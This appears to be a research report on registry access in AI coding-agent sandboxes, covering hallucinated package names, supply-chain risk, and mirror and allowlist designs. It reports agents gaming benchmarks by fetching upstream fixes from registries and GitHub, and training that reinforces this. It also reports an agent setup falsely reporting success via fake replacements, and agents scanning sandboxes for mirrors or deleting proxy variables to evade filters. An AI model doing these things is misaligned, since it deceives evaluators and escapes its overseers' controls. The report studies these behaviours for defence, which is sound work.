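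The average does not show how the installations are distributed. The 480 errors could involve 480 different names or the same name 480 times. The middle row of the table assumes that 20 tasks each produce a different invented name on every attempt, with 24 attempts per task, as in LEGO-RL.

| Distribution of the 480 errors | Chance that someone has registered at least one of the names | Rollouts affected by each registered name |
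|---|---|---|
| 480 different names | 99.5% | 1 |
| 20 names, 24 times each | 20% | 24 |
| One name | 1.1% | 480 |

These chances also assume that people register names independently. The expected number of installations is 5.3 in every row, but which row is most dangerous depends on the kind of harm. If every sandbox holds the same valuable key, one hostile installation is enough to steal it, so many different names are worse. If the concern is corrupted training data, the number of affected rollouts matters more, and 480 installations of the same package could do far more damage than one.

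An attacker can also make the outcome in the last row much more likely. The 1.1% covers registrations in general, not those by someone targeting a particular training run. Du and colleagues have published their list of training tasks, and many tests are public too, so an attacker could use them to find the name that a similar model invents most often.

Raj and Sahu's figure for the share of wrong names that exist is much higher. Their software flagged 179 of 823 package suggestions from local models as hallucinated, but about half of the flagged names were already on PyPI. Using half instead of 1.1% would raise the estimate from 5.3 installations to 240. But their software also flagged packages that exist and merely look suspicious. The name `pil`, which is only Pillow's import name in lower case, accounts for 36 of the flags. Their figure therefore can't replace Churilov's, though it is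 a reminder that the estimate leaves out wrong packages that existed before a model suggested them. The estimate also leaves out malicious registries and takeovers such as the one at LiteLLM.

### How this differs from a developer's laptop

A single rollout is often a worse target than a laptop because a well-designed container starts without secrets and is soon deleted. A laptop may hold years of saved passwords and stay in use long after an infection.

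But LEGO-RL repeats the same task 24 times from the same starting point, which a laptop's owner rarely does. If a task reliably leads the model to a hostile package, every pass through the training tasks gives the attacker another set of chances. Developers can also fix the problem for all rollouts at once by changing the image or the network rules.

Bagmar and Saraf point out that coding tools on a laptop often approve install commands automatically. The laptop's owner can still read what the agent did. BixBench3 attempts, however, averaged 695 model turns, far too many for people to read across hundreds of runs. Koch and colleagues had a language model review the attempts afterwards for ten kinds of failure, such as using the wrong method or repeating a failed command, but none concerned security. The agents had to record the tools and versions they used, though, which would help a developer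 search the runs for a package later found to be malicious.

The agent also has a stronger incentive to get the installation to work. LEGO-RL gives a single reward at the end, which depends on whether the tests pass and not on where the packages came from. In BixBench3, the lowest-scoring attempts more often failed to set up the software they needed. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) tested agents on projects with a dependency that they could not download without credentials. SetupX, a setup system, sometimes reported success when the tests passed only because the agent had made a fake replacement. Those agents did not install a stranger's package, but an agent under the same pressure might do so if one with a suitable name existed. It is still unclear whether training makes agents less careful about what they install.

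Finally, a training sandbox may be connected to systems far more valuable than its own contents. LEGO-RL's sandboxes send requests to the servers that run the model, and the training system regularly sends those servers updated weights, the numbers that make up the model. To get the weights, an attacker whose package can send these requests would also need a flaw in the servers or a credential with too many permissions.

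## How does access to registries distort rewards and test scores?

A registry can distort test scores and training rewards even if every package on it is harmless. Many coding tasks come from real bugs in public projects. The agent receives the project as it was before the bug was fixed, and hidden tests check the agent's own fix. But the maintainers have since fixed the bug, so if the project is published as a package, the agent can download the fixed version from the registry and copy the fix.

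The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) left the internet open while testing models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, so that agents could install dependencies. It found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes cheated by looking up newer code on GitHub, and sometimes by using pip to install the latest version of the library it was supposed to repair and then reading the source.

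The model solved only two of 498 tasks with the help of newer code, and CAISI found no such successes for four other models. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, gives a combined figure of at least 0.1% of attempts for lookups on GitHub and through package managers, so the registries' share is unknown. Those models date from 2025. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists searching package archives for a fix among the shortcuts agents take.

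### How training rewards fetching

In training, a copied answer also changes the model. Suppose two of eight attempts pass because the agent fetched the fix, and the six in which it didn't fetch the fix fail. Under LEGO-RL's formula, the advantage A is about +1.7 for each passing attempt and −0.6 for each failing one, so training makes fetching more likely.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, trained a nine-billion-parameter model in sandboxes that held each project's full history of changes, including the later fix. The share of rollouts in which the model looked at that later history rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. Looking added 0.30 to the average reward, where a solved task earns 1.

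This history was inside the sandbox, so the figures don't measure the use of registries. But a fix taken from a registry would earn the same reward, so training would tend to reinforce it too. It isn't known how quickly a model would learn to do this.

*SWE-Master* (2026) offers some evidence that fetching solutions is a learned skill. Its developers blocked attempts to do so throughout training. When they later unblocked the commands that read history, the model's score fell slightly. They suggest that the model had never learned to use those commands well to find solutions.

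A developer can correct an inflated test score by closing the shortcut and rerunning the test, but as Liu and colleagues point out, a model that has learned to fetch answers needs retraining.

### How much fetched answers add to a score

Liu and colleagues also tested a 27-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repair tasks. It succeeded in 39 of 60 attempts (65%) with the history and network open and 30 of 60 (50%) with both closed. If the two sets of attempts are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −2 to +32 percentage points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

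Of the 39 successes, 19 involved a shortcut. The agent took the fix from the history in 17 of these and fetched source code over the network in seven, so it used both in at least five and only the network in at most two.

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports a larger study from June 2026 by Cursor, the coding assistant company. Closing both routes cut the SWE-bench Pro score of Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

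Cursor did not report scores with only one route closed, so it is unclear how many points came from the network. The closest substitute is an audit of 731 attempts by Opus 4.8, in which a model read each attempt without knowing whether it had passed. The agent found the fix on the public web in 57% of attempts and in the project's history in 9%. Jain gives these as shares of all attempts, but Liu and colleagues describe them as shares of the cheating cases. The 14.1-point fall can't be divided between the routes in the same proportion, because an agent that loses one route may use the other.

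The score also fell much less than one would expect from the amount of copying. Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes, which account for about 55 of its 87.1 points. If closing the routes affected only those tasks, the model still solved about three-quarters of them without the answer. Some of the lost points may also come from legitimate work that needed the web.

Neither score measures how much registries contributed. Cursor's stricter setup still let agents install dependencies from a list of approved registries, so a fix that an agent took from one of them could count towards the 73.0%. Separately, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken.

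Newer models may cheat less, but the evidence is hard to interpret. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) compared how often models cheated on SWE-bench Pro tasks they had passed. Confirmed cheating rose from 24% of these tasks for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it fell from 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for GPT-6 Astra. The paper does not attribute the declines to better alignment, because the runs differed in whether agents could reach the history and the network.

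### Why blocking GitHub is not enough

When agents lose one way of getting a solution, they often find another. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, describe training teams of agents on 147 kinds of task. After they removed the later history from one set of repair tasks, teams fetched the project or its fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 attempts. Those attempts scored 0.58 on average, and the rest scored 0.05. In another set, 11 of the 19 perfect scores involved fetching something over the network.

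Zarov and colleagues couldn't always cut off the network, because preparing some tasks required downloading projects and dependencies. They also found that a package service can provide the same code as GitHub. A public service that supplies copies of Go packages can provide any later state of a task's own project, including changes the maintainers never released under a version number. Copies of the project under other owners' names can also contain the fix.

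To fix this, they let agents download other Go packages but refuse requests for the task's own project and its copies. They do not report how often agents had used this route.

*VulnBump* (Pasiunaite, McMorrow and colleagues, 2026), a test from the security company Snyk, is a more difficult case. In its 307 tasks, agents must replace vulnerable dependencies in 43 real projects without breaking the projects. Agents need new package versions to do this, so the designers left registries open. They removed each project's later history and blocked GitHub and several sites that copy its files.

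About 25 of the projects are libraries whose later releases are on the registries, and those releases may show how the maintainers carried out the same upgrade. Pasiunaite and colleagues acknowledge this, but they can't check whether Claude Code, one of the agents they tested, looked at the releases, because they didn't keep its transcripts. They expect any leak to have favoured Claude Code over Snyk's own agent. But with the same model and scan results, Snyk's agent passed 90.2% of tasks and Claude Code passed 77.5%. Leakage is therefore unlikely to explain the ranking, though it could have raised Claude Code's score.

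Other evaluators have blocked only some of the places where an agent could find a fix. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes hiding each project's history until grading and blocking five GitHub addresses, and warns that these measures may not be comprehensive. Blocking those addresses leaves copies of the fixed code in package registries.

### The same task six months later

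Scores can also change because the packages on a registry have changed, a problem called drift. Suppose a project requires version 2.0 or later of a charting library. In January a model repairs the project, the sandbox installs 2.9, the newest version, and the tests pass. In March the library's maintainers release version 3.0, which removes a function that the project uses. In July the same model writes the same repair, but the sandbox installs 3.0, the project crashes and the tests fail.

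Drift can reverse the ranking of two models tested at different times. Suppose the first model solved 60 of 100 tasks in January, and changes in dependencies then made four of those 60 impossible. A new model that would have solved 62 tasks in January, including those four, scores 58 in July. It looks worse than the first model, which would score only 56 if retested.

Version drift can penalise correct work during training. If an agent reinstalls a dependency in one attempt and gets the new version, but keeps the image's older copy in another, only the second attempt may pass. Training would then discourage the first attempt even if its repair was correct. Zarov and colleagues warn about such false failures because training treats them as real results and they can depend on what the agent did.

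VulnBump shows several ways in which results can shift:

- Three of its JavaScript projects have no lockfile, so their dependencies can change between the first test run and the grading.
- Snyk's agent broke one project by allowing a range of versions for a package, which brought in a new major version of a database driver.
- A vulnerability that became public between two sets of runs, three days apart, changed the recommended version in two tasks.

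Small updates can also break software. Pasiunaite and colleagues cite a study of Java packages in which 20.1% of updates that should have been compatible contained a breaking change. Most programs don't use the part that changed, and only 7.9% of those in the study's sample would have broken. A test with hundreds of tasks, each with many dependencies, could still lose several tasks over six months.

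Developers can limit drift by installing the dependencies once and storing them in an image, or by recording exact versions. CVE-Bench, a test of hacking ability, switched to recorded versions so that its environments could be rebuilt identically, according to ddkang in *CVE-Bench v2.0*. But an image can contain software newer than the version the task needs. Jain describes an agent that tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in `jq`, a tool for processing data. The attempt failed because the image contained a later version without the bug. The agent inferred that somebody had already fixed the bug and went looking for the fix.

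Drift also affects invented names, because an install command that fails in January can succeed in July if somebody registers the name in between.

### The case for keeping access

Choosing and installing packages is part of a programmer's job, so a test that prevents it may measure the wrong thing. When Claude Code had to find safe versions for the 307 VulnBump tasks without Snyk's help, it chose a version that Snyk still flagged as vulnerable in 64 of them. A sandbox with every dependency already installed would have hidden this weakness. A model trained only in such sandboxes also gets no practice at checking packages before installing them.

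Removing network access can change which skills a task requires. In a task that asked agents to reconstruct a robot's description, three AI models copied the answer from public repositories, so Luo and colleagues blocked the network. Only one of nine new attempts passed. In that attempt, the agent tried to install a library for reading 3D models, failed and wrote its own replacement. The solution was honest, but the task now partly tested whether agents could work without a common package.

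CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that agents used the internet mostly to install packages. CAISI decided to run its coding tests fully offline but to allow package installation and access to a few approved sites in its cybersecurity tests. It had allowed internet access on SWE-bench Verified but found that other evaluators had been running the benchmark without it, so scores from the two setups are not directly comparable.

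Designers can avoid some of this conflict by separating setup, work and grading. During setup, they download the project and its dependencies before the agent starts. During the work phase, the agent gets only the access that the task requires. During grading, the tests may need access that the agent did not have. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, prepared working environments in advance for one of its studies so that agents could start on the code at once, as the projects' maintainers would.

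| Designers | Setup | Work | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | Remove the history | Allow only approved registries | Restore the history |
| Liu and colleagues, on SWE-bench Pro | Remove the later history | Block the outside network | Supply dependencies through a proxy |
| Zarov and colleagues | Allow the downloads that setup needs | Apply rules written for the task | Widen access for some tasks |
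| Pasiunaite and colleagues | Install dependencies and remove the later history | Open registries and block GitHub | Install dependencies again in a fresh container |

The last of these designs makes installation part of the grade. An agent can get a project working in its own session without recording a change that the project needs. The strict installation in the fresh container failed in 30 VulnBump attempts by Claude Code, 19 of which passed every other check. Grading in the original container could have missed the mistake.

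Offline grading also rules out some tasks. Liu and colleagues dropped nine SWE-bench Verified tasks because the official tests needed the internet, so even a correct repair would have failed offline.

Jain suggests building tests from private code as another way to keep access. Agents can then use their normal tools without finding the fix on the public web, but they still risk installing a hostile package.

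## Can a model be stopped from naming packages that do not exist?

Developers who let agents access a registry can still try to make the model invent fewer package names. They can show it real names before it answers, have it check its answer, retrain it, or restrict it to names on a list. A list eliminates invented names wherever it is applied. But none of these methods shows that a package is safe, because an attacker can register an invented name and so make it real.

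### Retrieval, self-checking and fine-tuning

Spracklen and colleagues tried three remedies on two open models writing Python.

- **Retrieval** puts real package names in the prompt. The team had a language model write questions that each of the 20,000 most popular PyPI packages could help to answer, which produced 65,000 statements of the form "Package X could answer questions about Y". For each task, software found the five statements closest in meaning and added them to the prompt.
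- **Self-checking** asks the model whether the packages it has just named are valid. If the model says that one is not, it must answer again without that package, up to five times.
- **Fine-tuning** trains the model further on chosen examples. The team removed the invented names from the answers in their main experiment and used the remaining 560,000 samples.

The table shows the share of package names that were invented.

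| Remedy | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Retrieval | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Self-checking | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| All three | 2.40% | 9.32% |

Self-checking barely helped CodeLlama, which tends to call every package valid, including its own inventions.

Fine-tuning worked best but made the models worse at programming. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, DeepSeek's success rate fell from 51.4% to 25.3% and CodeLlama's from 19.6% to 16.4%. *PackMonitor* gives a similar loss for DeepSeek but a much larger one for CodeLlama, 14.0 percentage points. It also reports that the fine-tuned models often ignored instructions about how to format their answers. Few developers would accept a loss as large as DeepSeek's in exchange for fewer invented names.

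Asking a second model may not help much if it resembles the first. Raj and Sahu built a system that rejected answers with suspicious package names and made a small Llama model try again, which fixed 28 of 114 rejected answers. The system then passed the remaining failures to a much larger Llama model, which produced an acceptable answer in only 14 of 85 cases, partly because the two models often invented the same names. Raj and Sahu recommend using a second model from a different family but did not test one. Such a model might still invent the names that matter most to an attacker, since Churilov found 104 names that models from four companies all invented.

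### Eight small models, seven defences

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, from August 2026, compares remedies that leave the model itself unchanged. Eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters recommended packages for 1,000 tasks in each of four programming languages. Besides retrieval and self-checking, the researchers tried five ways of choosing the next token, the word or part of a word that a model writes at each step:

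- **Greedy decoding** always takes the most likely token.
- **Nudging** takes tokens from another model when the main model is unsure.
- **Contrastive decoding** favours tokens that a stronger model finds likelier than a weaker one does.
- **DoLa** makes a similar comparison between the late and early layers of a single model.
- **ALCD** applies DoLa's comparison only at selected tokens.

These are the results for Python, with all eight models combined.

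| Defence | Package names suggested | Invented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79,965 | 24.7% |
| Retrieval | 59,910 | 11.5% |
| Self-checking | 39,465 | 19.0% |
| Greedy decoding | 47,796 | 19.3% |
| Nudging | 17,628 | 21.3% |
| Contrastive decoding | 24,489 | 26.7% |
| ALCD | 49,257 | 27.6% |
| DoLa | 51,540 | 32.3% |

On average, retrieval more than halved the rate of invented package names, while contrastive decoding, ALCD and DoLa raised it. The effects varied widely between models. DoLa raised the rate from 35.6% to 87.3% for the smallest DeepSeek model but cut it from 35.1% to 13.2% for the smallest Qwen model. The researchers used one configuration of each method throughout, so careful tuning might improve the results. But an invented name is often a model's most likely output, and adjusting the probabilities gives the model no new information about which packages are in the registry.

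A defence can also reduce invented names by making the model suggest fewer packages overall, so the researchers also measured whether the suggestions suited the task. Greedy decoding had the best average balance among the methods they scored on both measures.

Retrieval lowered the rate of invented names in all but one of the 16 tests in Ruby and Rust, but raised it for seven of the eight models in JavaScript, by an average of 12.7 percentage points across all eight. The researchers suspect a problem with their npm index or its settings. In Python, *PackMonitor* found that retrieval changed the rates of five models by less than three points and slightly raised one of them. Developers would need to test retrieval on their own model and language before relying on it.

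The researchers also wrote prompts that told the models to install packages that don't exist. Without a defence, 65.6% to 80.3% of the Python names the models gave were invented, depending on the model. Retrieval reduced this to between 11.4% and 60.8%. Either retrieval or self-checking gave the best result in 29 of 32 combinations of model and language, and the other methods gave no consistent protection. Retrieval can therefore help somewhat when an agent reads a nonexistent package name in a project's instructions, but even the best result left about one name in nine invented.

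For an agent, the equivalent of retrieval is a search, which agents often skip. Spira and colleagues suggest changing the fetching tool to require a search first, so that the model would no longer decide whether to search. A required search could still turn up copied mistakes such as `react-codeshift`.

### Unlearning

Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, tried to get the benefit of fine-tuning without the damage. Their method, Adaptive Unlearning, works in a loop:

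1. The model writes code for prompts that tend to produce invented names, then lists the packages the code needs.
2. Software looks up each name in a saved copy of PyPI's index. It labels every token in the list as part of a real name, part of an invented name, or other text.
3. Training makes the real names more likely and the invented names less likely, while keeping the other text close to what the model wrote before.
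4. When a prompt stops producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and the loop continues.

Training tries to minimise a weighted sum of three penalties:

L = 1.00 × L(real) + 1.25 × L(invented) + 1.00 × L(other)

The first penalty grows when the model gives low probability to real names, the second when it gives high probability to invented names, and the third when it gives low probability to the other text. An early version had no third penalty, and the model's coding ability deteriorated severely.

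The method cut the share of invented names from 21.2% to 2.6% in a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, and from 27.8% to 6.1% in one with 16 billion. The smaller model's average score on four coding tests rose slightly, from 67.0% to 68.6%, but the larger model's fell from 77.4% to 73.2%. A simpler method, which only trains the model to avoid invented names, reduced the larger model's rate to 13.8% but barely lowered its coding ability.

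The researchers trained the model on 20 prompts chosen because they produced many invented names, then tested it on 40 rewordings of those prompts. The improvement held when the wording changed, which is useful if a company wants to fix invented names that users have reported. The test didn't include new tasks, so it doesn't show whether the model would invent fewer names on them.

The method also only checks that a name exists. In one example, training made the model much more likely to recommend `wsgiref` for a web framework, a module that comes with Python and doesn't need to be installed.

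### Removing invalid names as the model writes

*PackMonitor*, first released in February 2026, doesn't try to teach the model anything. It relies on the fact that a registry's names form a finite list, so software can work out which continuations of a partly written name could still become a listed one. The process has six steps:

1. Before anyone uses the model, the software compiles 706,618 PyPI names into an automaton, a kind of map that shows which characters can follow any given beginning.
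2. As the model writes, a parser follows the text. It does nothing while the model writes prose or ordinary code.
3. When the model writes `pip install` in a code block, the parser switches on the restriction.
4. At each step, the software considers every token the model could write next. It allows a token only if adding it to the name so far gives the beginning of at least one listed name.
5. It sets the scores of all the other tokens to minus infinity, so the model cannot choose them.
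6. It allows a space or line break, which would end the name, only if the name so far is complete and on the list. After a space, the same restriction applies to the next name. After a line break, it switches off.

A model normally turns its scores into probabilities by comparing all the tokens in its vocabulary. Under the restriction, it compares only the set A of allowed tokens. If a token v has the score ℓ(v), its probability becomes

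p(v) = exp(ℓ(v)) / Σ exp(ℓ(u)), where the sum covers every token u in A,

and any token outside A has a probability of zero.

The paper gives the example of a model that suggests `google-protobuf`, which is not on PyPI, instead of `protobuf`. Suppose the model has already written `google-` and gives `protobuf` a 90% chance of coming next, `auth` 6% and `genai` 2%. If the software allowed only listed names, and `google-auth` and `google-genai` were the only ones with that beginning, their chances would become 75% and 25%. Both packages are real, but neither does what the user needs. The software can't go back and delete `google-`, so the model can no longer reach the right name. The restriction guarantees a real name, but pip may then install the wrong package, which is harder to notice than the error it would have given for a name that doesn't exist.

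In tests on five models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, restricting package names to those in PyPI's index cut the rate of invented names to zero, from between 3.25% and 8.39%. This follows from the design, because the researchers used the same index to judge the names. The result confirms that the software works as intended, but doesn't measure how often the models chose a suitable package.

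The restriction slowed answers by 7% to 28%, or 0.06 to 0.58 seconds. The paper's summary gives an upper figure of 0.3 seconds, but its detailed results show 0.58 for CodeLlama. Scores on HumanEval did not change. This was almost certain to happen, because its problems ask for short functions that seldom need an install command, so the restriction would rarely switch on.

The tests cover only `pip install` commands in chat answers, not `requirements.txt` files, Dockerfiles or complete agent sessions. The restriction as tested would not stop an agent from adding an invented name to `requirements.txt` and then installing from that file. The authors expect the method to work with other package managers, given the right package lists. Applying it requires control over how the model chooses tokens, so customers of a commercial model would depend on the provider.

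### Why checking that a name exists is not enough

A simpler way to use a list is to let the model answer freely and then reject any name the registry doesn't have. Spracklen and colleagues dismiss this as a defence because a package that an attacker has registered would pass. Installing a rejected name would have failed anyway, but the check still has some value because it lets an agent correct its mistake before somebody registers the name.

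Raj and Sahu tried to cover this gap by adding a second check. Their software looks up each name on PyPI and, if the package exists, a classifier estimates from its name and public details whether it is genuine. The software flagged 21.7% of the package suggestions in their test, and about half of those flags were for packages that existed. Spracklen and colleagues found the same average for open models in 2024, but the two figures are not comparable because theirs counts only names missing from the registry.

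Raj and Sahu describe the existing packages as squats or low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. If so, a lookup would have missed half the dangerous suggestions. But they did not inspect all the packages, and some of the flags look like mistakes. They list `taskgraph` as suspicious while describing it as Mozilla's. Another flagged name, `haystack`, belonged to a genuine project that now uses `haystack-ai`. Some flags for missing names are also wrong, including the one for `pkg-resources`, a module that comes with setuptools, a common Python packaging tool.

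The number of maintainers PyPI lists and whether the package links to GitHub provide 82% of the classifier's signal. PyPI's public data usually omits the maintainers, so small genuine packages, especially new ones, can look suspicious. A rule that flags a package only if it has no listed maintainers and no link to GitHub did as well as the classifier. Both had F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, close to the maximum of 1. But each model's test included only 2 to 12 invented names. An attacker can also add a link to GitHub in a minute, and Raj and Sahu did not test the classifier against anyone who tried to fool it.

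### Oracle poisoning

A fake package name that has been registered can pass a check against the registry. If developers also use the registry to decide what a model should learn, training meant to stop the model from inventing names can instead teach it to use the fake one. *LLM Ghostbusters* calls this oracle poisoning, the oracle being the source that training treats as correct.

Suppose a model recommends the same non-existent package in 30% of its answers to a common question. Adaptive Unlearning would normally reduce that share towards zero. But if an attacker registers the name the day before the developers copy PyPI's index, the software labels the name as real and training makes the model recommend it more often. The measured rate of invented names would fall either way, so the developers would see nothing wrong in the training results.

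The paper describes this danger but does not test it. It would seldom happen by chance, because people had registered only about 1% of the invented names in Churilov's study after six months. A deliberate attacker would make it more likely by registering the names that models invent most often, which are also the names developers most need to suppress.

Other remedies are vulnerable to poisoning to different degrees. Fine-tuning has the same weakness if developers use the registry to filter the examples. With PackMonitor, updating the list can make a fake name available to the model, but it does not increase the model's preference for that name. Retrieval from the 20,000 most popular packages is harder to poison because the attacker's package would first have to become popular or appear popular.

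*LLM Ghostbusters* recommends using a copy of the registry that somebody has audited for such names, but auditing hundreds of thousands of packages is a large job. An easier precaution would be to use a copy made before the model's release, which can't contain names that people registered after seeing the model's answers. That copy would also lack newer genuine packages, and it could still contain names that attackers took from older models.

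### Checks between the agent and the installer

Another approach is to inspect each package before the installer runs, without restricting which names the model can produce. Nesbitt's *package security defenses for ai agents* (2026) recommends rejecting packages below a certain age or popularity, checking the record of who built each package, and asking a person to review new dependencies. Nesbitt also suggests comparing each installation with the task, so that someone gets an alert if an agent fixing a web page's styling tries to install a cryptography package.

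Each check has a gap that earlier cases make visible.

| Check | What it can catch | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the package | A name that an attacker has just registered | An attacker who waits, or a takeover of an old package |
| Publisher and build record | An anonymous or careless upload | A takeover like TanStack's, which had a valid build record |
| Number of downloads | An unknown package | A popular fake, such as the empty `huggingface-cli` with its thousands of downloads |
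| Human approval | A name or history that looks wrong to the reviewer | A plausible name, or a reviewer who approves without looking |

Nesbitt gives no error rates, and there is little evidence elsewhere. Bagmar and Saraf's test of their command checker is little help, because they designed the checker around the attacks used in the test.

*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) tests a check that gives the probability that a package name is invented or hostile, rather than a yes or no. The probability is about 98% if PyPI does not have the name. It is 25% to 40% if the package appeared within the past 180 days and also has only one release, no named author or almost no description. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui chose these lower figures by judgement rather than measurement.

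The study tested the check on 1,734 pieces of code from six models. The check raised ten flags that a simple lookup did not, all for two real packages that the study does not claim are malicious. The reported difference from a lookup is statistically significant (p = 0.002), but this means only that the two checks behave differently. The study defines an invented name as one missing from PyPI, so by its own definition all ten extra flags were false alarms. The test cases came from models' answers, not known malware, so the results do not show what share of malicious packages the check would catch.

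False alarms matter because hostile packages are rare. Suppose agents try to install 10,000 packages, of which five are hostile, and a check catches four of the five but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The check would raise about 104 warnings, only four of them correct. A reviewer who finds that 25 out of 26 warnings are false may start approving every flagged package. Raising the threshold for a warning would produce fewer warnings but let more hostile packages through.

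A programmer who adds a few dependencies a month can review and approve each one. That is much harder on a machine where agents install hundreds, and impossible in a training run with 100,000 rollouts. In training, the check would have to block packages automatically, and every false alarm could make a correct attempt fail and teach the model to avoid a good package.

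## What do mirrors and allowlists protect against?

Developers can also use a mirror, an allowlist or both to set in advance what a sandbox can download, so that nobody has to judge each installation. Both terms cover several arrangements, some of which would deliver an attacker's package just as PyPI would.

### Three kinds of mirror

Suppose models often invent the package name `invented-charts`, and an attacker registers it on PyPI on 1 June. On 10 June an agent runs `pip install invented-charts` in a sandbox that can't reach PyPI, so pip sends its request to the developer's internal mirror.

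If the mirror fetches packages on request, it downloads the malicious package from PyPI, stores a copy and passes it to pip, so the agent gets the attacker's code. Mirrors of this kind save network traffic and can keep working when PyPI is down, but they don't filter anything. They could even prolong the attack, because they may keep serving their copy after PyPI has removed the original.

A mirror that holds only approved packages refuses the request, whether or not anyone has registered the name. Its protection depends on the approval process. If reviewers accept any plausible name, or software approves whatever exists on PyPI, the mirror offers little more protection than the first kind. Approving all future versions of a package, rather than one version, also leaves users exposed to takeovers, in which an attacker puts hostile code into a new version of a trusted package.

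A frozen mirror holds the registry as it was on a certain date. A snapshot from 1 May doesn't contain `invented-charts`, so the request fails, but one from 8 June contains it and would keep delivering it indefinitely. A frozen mirror therefore helps only if the hostile package is newer than the snapshot. In Churilov's study, a snapshot from the day of the tests would have excluded all 25 of the invented names that people registered in the following six months. It would still have included any hostile packages that attackers had already published under names invented by older models.

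The table adds a second case, in which criminals take over a popular package on 7 June and publish a hostile version.

| Mirror | Request for `invented-charts` on 10 June | Request for the popular package on 10 June |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches on request | Attacker's package | Hostile version, if it is still on PyPI or in the mirror's store |
| Approved packages only | Refusal | Hostile version only if the approval covers new versions |
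| Frozen on 1 May | Refusal | Older, genuine version |
| Frozen on 8 June | Attacker's package | Hostile version, if it was still on PyPI on 8 June |

Snapshots are a good defence against short takeovers. One malicious LiteLLM release was on PyPI for about two hours, so a snapshot taken at a random moment in a 30-day month would have had about a 0.3% chance of including it (2 of 720 hours). A mirror that fetches on request would have stored the malware if a single agent had requested the latest version during those two hours. However, a snapshot also lacks any new packages and security fixes released after it was taken.

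### Three kinds of allowlist

An allowlist can apply to hosts, request paths or packages. Suppose the sandbox has no mirror and the agent again asks for `invented-charts` on 10 June.

An allowlist limits which servers the sandbox may contact. If PyPI is on it, the agent still installs the attacker's package. The list would, however, have blocked the outside registry in Bagmar and Saraf's booby-trapped projects, and it can prevent malware from sending stolen keys to the attacker's own server. It is less effective if it includes a site such as GitHub, where anyone can store data.

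A list of request paths is more precise. When pip looks up this package, it requests `/simple/invented-charts/` from PyPI. A rule that permits only the paths of certain packages blocks this request, but a rule that permits everything under `/simple/` lets it through. Blocking the path may not be enough, because PyPI stores package files on a separate host, and an agent that has a file's address can download it directly. Path rules also require the developer to decrypt the sandbox's traffic, since an encrypted web request normally reveals the host but not the path.

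Rules can also filter requests by HTTP method, which distinguishes fetching from sending. Such a rule can let an agent install packages from npm but stop it from publishing them. A list of allowed hosts can't do this because npm uses the same host for both. Blocking publication matters now that agents have reportedly published malware on public registries.

An allowlist blocks `invented-charts` because nobody has added it. It works much like a mirror of approved packages and has the same weakness if its entries are names without versions. It must also include every dependency of every package on it, or installations of approved packages will fail.

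### Four published designs

Several AI developers described their network rules in 2026. They wanted agents to be able to install packages but not to find solutions online or cause damage outside the sandbox.

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that runs sandboxes for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. One unit of the system starts about 3 million sandboxes a day. Whoever requests a sandbox specifies which package mirrors it can reach for that task. One example allows PyPI and blocks npm. If an agent in that sandbox invents a JavaScript package name, the mistake is harmless because the agent can't reach npm.

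DSec enforces these permissions with a small filter program for each sandbox, which checks the address, port and protocol of its traffic. The filter can tell mirrors apart but not packages. Narrow permissions are useful because agents look for alternatives. Huang and colleagues report that agents scanned the network for reachable mirrors. The team did not evaluate these controls, so it is unclear how often they stopped anything.

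*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes rules that can send an agent's registry requests to an internal mirror or a selected snapshot. Traffic the rules allow then passes through a shared service, which logs each request with the identity of the sandbox that made it.

Logs help after an attack, though they don't prevent one. Reflection generated more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks of training. If PyPI announced that `invented-charts` was malicious, the company could search the logs for the sandboxes that had fetched it and discard their rollouts. To inspect encrypted traffic, Reflection makes the sandbox's software trust Reflection's own certificate, which breaks programs that accept only one particular certificate.

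For Avalon-M1, Zarov and colleagues wrote ordered lists of rules that allow or refuse each request by its host, path and method. Task-specific rules come first, followed by ready-made rules for common registries and a final rule that refuses everything else. The order matters in Go tasks, for example, where the rule that refuses the project's own code has to come before the general rule that allows Go packages, which would otherwise let the request through.

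The rules can change while a sandbox is running. The system switches from the setup rules to a stricter set before the agent's first command, and the switch closes every connection opened under the old rules. If those connections stayed open, the agent might keep using them.

Zarov and colleagues also made blocked requests fail quickly with an error message containing the reason, so the agent doesn't waste time on a download that will never finish. A trial mode logs the requests the rules would block but lets them through, so developers can find mistakes before they affect rewards.

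Arctic-SWE addresses a simpler way around the rules. Developers often route a sandbox's traffic through a filtering proxy by setting environment variables, which pip and many other programs read. But the agent can delete these variables and bypass the filter if the network allows direct connections. Liu and colleagues therefore block direct connections in the network itself. Whatever the agent does to its settings, the sandbox can reach only the training system and a package proxy that requires authentication.

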